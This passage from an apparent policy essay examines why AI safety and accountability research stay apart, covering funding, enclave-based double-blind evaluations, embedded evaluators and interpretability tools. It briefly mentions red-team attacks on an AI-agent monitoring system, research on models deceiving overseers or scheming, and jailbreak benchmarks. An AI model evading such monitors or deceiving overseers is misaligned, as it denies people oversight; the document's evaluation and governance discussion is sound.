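### Whether funding caused the separation

The funding documents strongly suggest that the funders have different aims. Open Philanthropy wanted to keep powerful AI systems under human control, while Humanity AI wants the people affected by AI to have more control over it. These aims are compatible, but they lead to different grant programmes.

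There is also good evidence that the funders select different topics. Schmidt Sciences excluded most interpretability research unrelated to deception, and Humanity AI excluded work that was mainly research. Humanity AI's first grants are stronger evidence than either exclusion because they show what the funder chose as well as what it requested. The calls from Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences do not show which applications succeeded, so these two funders may have chosen a broader or narrower range of work than their calls describe.

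Neither finding shows that funding caused the two traditions to separate. Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship data cover 2020 to 2025, and Humanity AI made its first pooled grants in 2026, so those grants cannot explain the gap in the data. Earlier funding might explain it, but according to LeClerc, ethics research used to get smaller sums from many universities, government agencies and foundations, with no dominant funder. It is harder to see how such a varied group could have kept accountability researchers away from interpretability.

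Existing research could also shape funding. Evaluators from an established field are likely to recognise that field's questions and support more of the same work. Their grants would then preserve a separation that already existed. This would still matter to a young researcher looking for a salary, but funding would not be the original cause of the separation.

Money seems to affect how researchers present their work, since it was one reason NLP researchers adopted the "mechanistic" label. But that doesn't show that researchers gave up audits for lack of funding.

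Funders could use records they already hold to investigate whether a lack of money is preventing joint work. Open Philanthropy could count how many of the expressions of interest it received in 2025 proposed work on discrimination, and compare their success rate with that of other proposals. If hardly any proposed such work, rejection by reviewers cannot be the main problem, though the wording of the call may have discouraged people from applying. To test for a causal effect, a funder could compare teams from both traditions that narrowly won a grant with similar teams that narrowly missed one. If money is the barrier, the winners should produce more joint work than the other teams over the next few years, and more than they would have produced with another funder's support.

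### The independence of company-funded research

Even when a funder will support joint work, accountability researchers may not want the money. LeClerc compares a safety researcher employed by an AI company to a building inspector on the construction company's payroll. The inspector might be honest, but the arrangement gives others reason to doubt the report.

A company can also benefit from funding research without interfering with the results. For example, it could pay for research on how future models might deceive their overseers but not for research on discrimination by its current products. LeClerc reports that some ethics researchers, including DAIR's founder Timnit Gebru, believe AI companies' interests have captured the safety agenda. They worry that companies will use safety tests as evidence of good conduct while present harms continue. An accountability researcher who works with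 one of these companies may lose credibility with donors who regard the company as part of the problem. This gives accountability researchers a reason to avoid many of the people who know most about model internals.

One reply is that another organisation can manage the money a company gives to researchers. A government institute runs the Alignment Project, and OpenAI provided only about a fifth of its funding. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the AI Safety Fund at first, but announced in 2025 that the institute would wind down. The OpenAI Foundation's community grants are unrestricted, and recipients can use any AI product or none.

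These arrangements make it harder for a donor to control a particular finding, but they do less to limit the donor's influence over which topics are studied. Companies that contributed to the Alignment Project knew it would pay for alignment research, whoever selected the grantees. Unrestricted grants leave recipients freer to set their own priorities, although a nonprofit that hopes for a second grant may still hesitate to criticise the donor.

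Company ties do not always prevent unwelcome findings. The hiring study had a co-author from Anthropic and still reported undisclosed bias in one of Anthropic's models. One paper cannot show how often companies discourage similar work, but it is a reason to judge studies by their methods and results as well as by who paid for them.

LeClerc would rather give accountability researchers their own technical tools, so they can study models without relying on people or companies they distrust. Humanity AI's preference for open-weight models could help. A grantee could examine a model's internals without the developer's money or permission, although in most cases a company would still have to choose to release the weights.

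## Attempts to lower the barriers and their results

A company can let outsiders study a model without publishing its weights. In August 2026, Google ran a Gemini model on a sealed machine so that an outside auditor could test it without either side seeing the other's secrets. The auditor saw the model's answers but not its internals. Even so, people have made more practical progress on access than on any other barrier, largely because safety organisations and AI companies wanted it for their own purposes. Work on shared conferences, training and standards of evidence has mostly produced proposals.

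### How a secure evaluation works

Secure evaluations use confidential computing, which encrypts data in a computer's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The protected part of the machine is called an enclave. The machine's chip derives a private key from secret numbers added at the factory and uses the key to sign a hash, a short code calculated from all the software running in the enclave. Changing a single line of the software would change the hash, so an outsider can check whether the enclave is running the agreed program.

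On its own, an enclave protects a customer from the owner of the computer. An evaluation has to protect two customers from each other as well. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out seven steps for doing this:

1. The developer prepares the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares the test questions and the code that analyses the answers.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that party no special power except to switch it off.
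3. Both check the signed hash.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each can supply a mock model or mock test for the other to practise on.
5. Both upload their real material, with any secret passages of code blacked out.
6. Each side reviews and approves the other's code.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever the two sides have agreed should receive it.

Reviewers can reasonably approve code with blacked-out passages because even secret code consists of ordinary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers. Software can confirm that a hidden passage uses only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

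This is enough for testing a model's answers. An auditor who wants to study the internals also needs a way to get measurements out without taking the weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that returns analytical signals, and a controlled exit that limits how much information can leave. To audit a hiring model, an auditor could send in paired résumés and a short program. The program would apply Karvonen and Marks's edit inside the enclave and run the résumés again, and only the selection rates before and after the edit would leave the enclave.

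The exit needs a limit because activations take up so much space. Suppose a model has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations for every word fragment it reads, stored at two bytes each. Each fragment then produces

32 × 4,096 × 2 ≈ 262,000 bytes

A model's activations for 1,000 résumés of 1,000 tokens each total about 262 gigabytes, roughly 16 times the size of an 8-billion-parameter model's weights. A company could reasonably worry about what a competitor might reconstruct from that much data. But a discrimination audit can report just two selection rates, which take up a few bytes and reveal almost nothing about the model's design. Such audits may therefore be among the easiest white-box analyses for a company to allow, at least technically.

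*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the encrypted hardware as ready for production use, but the interface is a design that still has to be built and tested.

### Three trials of secure enclaves

The non-profit OpenMined, which develops the software that coordinates such evaluations, describes an early trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran a second trial using interpretability tools. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report its results on behalf of Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave, in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. The Gemini test was the third trial.

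| | OpenMined, 2024 | Pour Demain, June 2026 | Gemini, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, as a stand-in for Anthropic's models | GLM-5.1, with about 744 billion parameters | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Were the weights secret? | No | No | Yes |
| Who had to agree | Anthropic and the UK's AISI | No developer | Google and the evaluators |
| What the evaluator could examine | Answers | Activations and answers | Answers |

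None of the three provided a view of a secret model's internals, which an accountability researcher would need to examine bias inside a commercial product.

Pour Demain's trial shows that combining encryption with interpretability tools is technically plausible. Encryption made GLM-5.1 about 33 per cent slower when the tools were attached, compared with about 7 per cent in ordinary use. The tools copy activations as each layer runs, which requires turning off a shortcut that normally lets the graphics processors work with few instructions from the rest of the computer. Without the shortcut, the processors need more instructions, each of which has to cross an encrypted link.

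The interpretability tools added more time than the encryption, though. McCann-Sayles and Verma also give timings for another model, which took 0.445 seconds in ordinary use, 1.567 seconds with the tools, and 2.168 seconds with the tools and encryption. The tools alone made this model about three and a half times slower. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that better-designed tools could avoid part of this slowdown.

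### What the Gemini test achieved

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the non-profit behind *Frontier AI Auditing*, was the main evaluator in the Gemini test. It used questions that no model had ever processed, drawn from AILuminate, a private set of safety tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in the Singaporean context.

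The double-blind evaluation hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents this design mainly as a way to stop models from learning the questions in advance. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. The public therefore learned that the method worked but not how safely the model had behaved.

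Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5 per cent, a figure from NVIDIA's earlier measurements of the same type of chip. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. OpenMined says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that developing the software took nearly a decade and more than 400 contributors. OpenMined's funders include Coefficient Giving, Google and the Christchurch Call, which campaigns against terrorist content online, so the money did not all come from AI safety.

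AVERI still had to trust Google in several ways. Gemini relies on proprietary components that the engineers could not replace in time, so some code was neither inspected nor on the approved list. Google's services signed and verified the report of what the enclave was running. An enclave's protection also depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the user, and in this test Google was both the cloud provider and the developer. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI warned more generally in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology cannot secure a whole system on its own.

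The secrecy of the questions may be the most useful part of the test for accountability researchers. An enclave would stop a company from preparing its model for an auditor's paired résumés, and a complete check of the code would make it much harder to substitute the answer to another question. Neither would show that customers use the model that was tested. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose in *Attestable Audits* that the checks be extended so that users can verify they are interacting with a model that passed.

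### Shared hardware for open-weight models

Most university groups cannot run the largest open-weight models on their own hardware. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is more than ten 80-gigabyte graphics cards can hold. The US National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University and funded by a $9 million grant from the National Science Foundation, runs such models on shared machines and has hosted Llama 3.1 405B. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop and sends it to the servers, which run it and return the requested values.

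A sociologist with an account would still need to know which activations to request. Orgad, Barez and colleagues observe in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that people outside interpretability rarely adopt its methods because they lack the expertise and have simpler alternatives. Free hardware lowers the cost for a team that already includes an interpretability researcher but does little to help form such a team.

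### Evaluators who work inside the companies

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends giving outside evaluators much the same access as a developer's own staff, usually in its offices. METR tried this first, at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The investigation of the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI was the second such assessment.

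In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar commitment. In November, Amodei went further and included embedded evaluators in a proposal for legislation (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

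Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. Under this proposal, outside evaluators could read activations if those staff can. That would be far more access than any enclave trial has allowed with a secret model. Stephen Casper, who led the case for white-box audits at FAccT, co-wrote the paper.

But the recommended minimum covers only the monitoring of a company's internal AI agents, the security controls on those agents, and whether models are aligned. It does not cover discrimination, so an embedded evaluator who investigated whether a model treated job applicants unfairly would be working outside the agreed scope. Charnock and colleagues want later assessments to cover more subjects and involve more organisations, which could eventually allow an accountability group to take part.

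A second objection is that evaluators may lose their independence. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the AI industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public while leading the race that Amodei wants to slow. An evaluator with a desk at the company depends on it for information, and perhaps for being invited back. After months of working alongside the staff, the evaluator may also start to see problems as they do.

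Charnock and colleagues suggest several protections. The company and the evaluators would agree on the terms in advance, and the evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter and have the final say over its contents. The company could remove sensitive information but not criticism, and the report would state whether any removal affected its conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

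These terms would protect an evaluator's report better than the evaluator's job, because a company that dislikes the findings could invite someone else next time. One answer, which MINT Research attributes to AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, is to let companies pay for audits but not choose the auditor. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't influence decisions. Apollo has an interest in the outcome, since it says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that it has taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator.

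A legal requirement would make evaluators less dependent on a company's goodwill. Amodei seems to accept this. He warned in November that big technology companies should not regulate themselves, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to commission independent audits every year, which will check whether they have complied with a law largely about catastrophic risk. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House body has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. So even where companies have no choice, outsiders will mostly investigate safety research questions.

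Another proposal from Apollo Research comes closer to accountability research. Under it, outsiders would review how a company trained a model, including each change of data during training, what staff noticed and what they did about it. MINT Research describes this review as covering the developer's conduct as well as the model. Ananny and Crawford made a similar demand in 2018. Apollo wants to find out whether training has taught a model to scheme, but the same records could show whether anyone noticed a racial gap and decided not to fix it.

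### Whether shared venues produce mixed teams

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has tried to bring both fields to one conference, which it first held in Paris in February 2025. Roytburg and Miller addressed their co-authorship study to the IASEAI community and praise IASEAI as a first act of unification, but note that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. A researcher could therefore attend the whole conference, hear talks from only one field and find no collaborators in the other.

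Roytburg and Miller want joint tracks, workshops and doctoral meetings that require technical and social scientists to write together. Their own paper might not qualify, because one works in a machine-learning department and the other in a computer science department. They did ask two graduate researchers, one with expertise in each field, to check their keywords. Such help is easier to arrange than co-authorship and does not appear in a co-authorship network.

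AIES accepted Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper on mechanistic explanation, but the two could write about what makes an explanation good without an auditor, a lawyer or access to hiring records. The paper is therefore weak evidence that AIES brings people from the two fields together.

The 2025 ICML workshop on actionable interpretability aimed to make the field more useful to other people. Orgad and colleagues, whose paper draws on the workshop's discussions, define work as actionable if it leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose other than interpretability. They judge it by how precisely it specifies the action and how well the researchers tested the result. Karvonen and Marks's hiring study would meet both criteria well, since it specifies an edit and measures the gap afterwards.

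For 21.8 per cent of submissions to the workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer flagged the paper as insufficiently actionable. One reviewer's flag was enough to count a paper, so this doesn't mean that a fifth of them were useless. But the share in interpretability as a whole is probably higher, because these papers were submitted to a workshop on that topic. Orgad and colleagues partly blame incentives, because conferences accept new methods without any demonstration of their use, and reviewers may dismiss applications as mere engineering.

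Twelve people wrote the paper, from universities in several countries and companies including Google DeepMind. They include Saphra and Wiegreffe, who described the rift between NLP researchers and mechanistic interpretability, and Fazl Barez, who led the survey of mechanistic interpretability. That rift has evidently narrowed. The paper doesn't list departments, but nothing in it suggests that an auditor or a lawyer took part. It treats policymakers and doctors as audiences who need explanations in their own terms, which falls well short of involving them in choosing the research question.

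### Philosophers in interpretability

The clearest mixed team came from a research centre rather than a conference. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) has nine authors, most of them at the University of Copenhagen. Six worked in philosophy, two in computer science, and Anders Søgaard in both. One case proves little, but it suggests that a shared employer and a senior researcher with a position in each department can help mixed teams form in a way that an annual meeting cannot.

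Some of Williams and colleagues' arguments would help with an audit. Interpretability researchers use "feature" both for something inside a model, such as a direction in its activations, and for what it represents. Williams and colleagues call the first the "vehicle" and the second the "content", terms borrowed from philosophy. In a hiring model, a vehicle that separates two racial groups might have career breaks rather than race as its content. An employer's lawyer would raise that possibility, so the distinction would be useful to auditors.

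They also argue that studying behaviour, including through outside audits, is part of the search for mechanisms rather than a separate and inferior activity. Researchers in biology and other sciences usually begin by describing what a system does, especially in unusual cases, and use that description to work out the mechanism. Similarly, an auditor who finds that a racial gap appears only when the prompt names an employer has given an interpretability researcher a phenomenon to explain.

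Schmidt Sciences centred its 2026 interpretability call on deception. Williams and colleagues ask what lying is and whether current models have the mental states it requires. An auditor may not need an answer, because a rejected applicant suffers the same harm whether the model lied about its reasons or got them wrong.

These philosophers work mostly on explanation, representation and the mind. Like accountability researchers, they care about clear concepts, but they do not have those researchers' knowledge of courts, workplaces or the people a system affects. A sociologist whose first question is who benefits from the model may not have the same success in joining interpretability research.

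### Letting experts question a model

Training everyone in both fields would take years. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* proposes software that would let experts in medicine or other subjects question a model without knowing how it works. In the main example, a family doctor doubts a model's diagnosis and asks for the reason. The system examines the model's internals and explains in medical terms that the model linked the patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, which is common at that age. The doctor knows this assumption is wrong for the patient's demographic group and asks for a correction. An AI agent then finds the components responsible, compares several ways of editing them, makes a permanent change and checks for side effects.

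Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice a mistake, and would count it as a failure if it made the expert trust a wrong answer. Accountability researchers could use this test unchanged. For example, an employment lawyer could ask a hiring model why it rejected an applicant, and researchers could measure how often the lawyer spotted a planted bias with and without the explanation.

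The proposal is a research agenda, and nobody has yet built the whole system. One of its examples also shows how a correction could do harm. A patient has a cough and is short of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The explanation shows that the model gave little weight to the flight, and Barez treats jet lag as the more probable diagnosis. But jet lag does not cause breathlessness, which after a long flight is a well-known warning sign of a blood clot in the lung. A doctor would probably catch this, but if someone missed it and permanently edited the model to favour jet lag, the edit could harm every later patient with the same symptoms.

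Permanent corrections therefore raise the starting question of accountability research, which is who has the authority to make them and who answers for the result. A recruiter could use the same system to remove a bias or introduce one. Barez's agenda includes technical checks for side effects, but somebody would also have to decide which experts may change a model, record each change and hear complaints about it.

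### Shared benchmarks and mixed review panels

Roytburg and Miller recommend benchmarks that test safety and fairness together, so that a model would have to both resist jailbreaks and treat groups equally. Such a benchmark would reveal whether developers had improved one at the expense of the other, provided that it reported both results or required a pass on each. A single average would hide the trade-off. If one model fails 1 per cent of jailbreak tests and has an 8-point hiring gap, and another fails 4 per cent and has a 1-point gap, their ranking depends on how much weight each harm gets.

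Such a benchmark would bring safety and ethics researchers closer together, but it might not involve model internals, since an auditor can measure both properties from outside. In a better test for accountability and model-internals research, organisers would hide a bias in an open-weight model, ask teams to find and repair it, and then measure selection rates on new applicants. AuditBench comes close because it includes a model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, but it scores only whether an investigator finds the behaviour.

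Roytburg and Miller also want panels of reviewers from both fields to judge joint work, since each reviewer could catch mistakes the others would miss. But these panels would use up the time of the few people willing to review outside their field, and FAccT's experience suggests that mixed reviewing produces many split decisions. Roytburg and Miller offer no trial of either idea. A conference could run a small trial of mixed panels by sending a sample of joint papers to both an ordinary panel and a mixed one, then comparing the errors each found.

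### A wider definition of safety

Some researchers want to broaden what counts as AI safety. In a 2023 editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that technical experts should not decide alone which risks count or whose values a safe system should follow. They called for a sociotechnical approach that considers people and institutions as well as models. In a 2025 review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argued that safety research already addresses many practical problems in current systems, and that equating it with existential risk excludes people who could contribute.

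An audit of a hiring model counts as safety research under a definition this wide, so the auditor could apply for safety grants and ask to join an embedded assessment without disguising the project. But a definition changes little unless funders and companies act on it. Charnock and colleagues recommend a minimum scope that leaves out discrimination, even though they say embedded evaluators would see the "broader sociotechnical context" of a developer's systems.

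Many accountability researchers have reason to fear that safety research would absorb their field if the two merged. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument" that unlikely catastrophes draw money, talent and attention away from harms that are already happening, especially to marginalised groups. A merged field could keep putting those harms second, because there would always be a larger hypothetical risk to deal with first. Safety researchers, in turn, complain that calls for justice are often too vague for engineers to act on. If a merged field responded by keeping only what engineers can measure, it would still measure the gap in interview rates but might stop studying the applicant's right to appeal.

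Roytburg and Miller's own plan for combining methods illustrates the worry. They suggest that interpretability could support deeper audits, which would help accountability researchers. In return, they would use participatory design, in which affected people help shape a system, to define the human values that overseers of advanced AI should enforce. Participants who joined to decide whether an employer should use a model at all could end up supplying data for its alignment.

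The fear of losing control of the research question applies more to some forms of cooperation than to others. An accountability group keeps that control when it borrows an activation edit for its own audit or runs experiments on shared hardware. The risk is greater when the group works inside a company, which has to agree to the scope. Charnock and colleagues' rule on editorial control would let evaluators publish unwelcome findings, but accountability researchers would also need the right to choose some of the questions.
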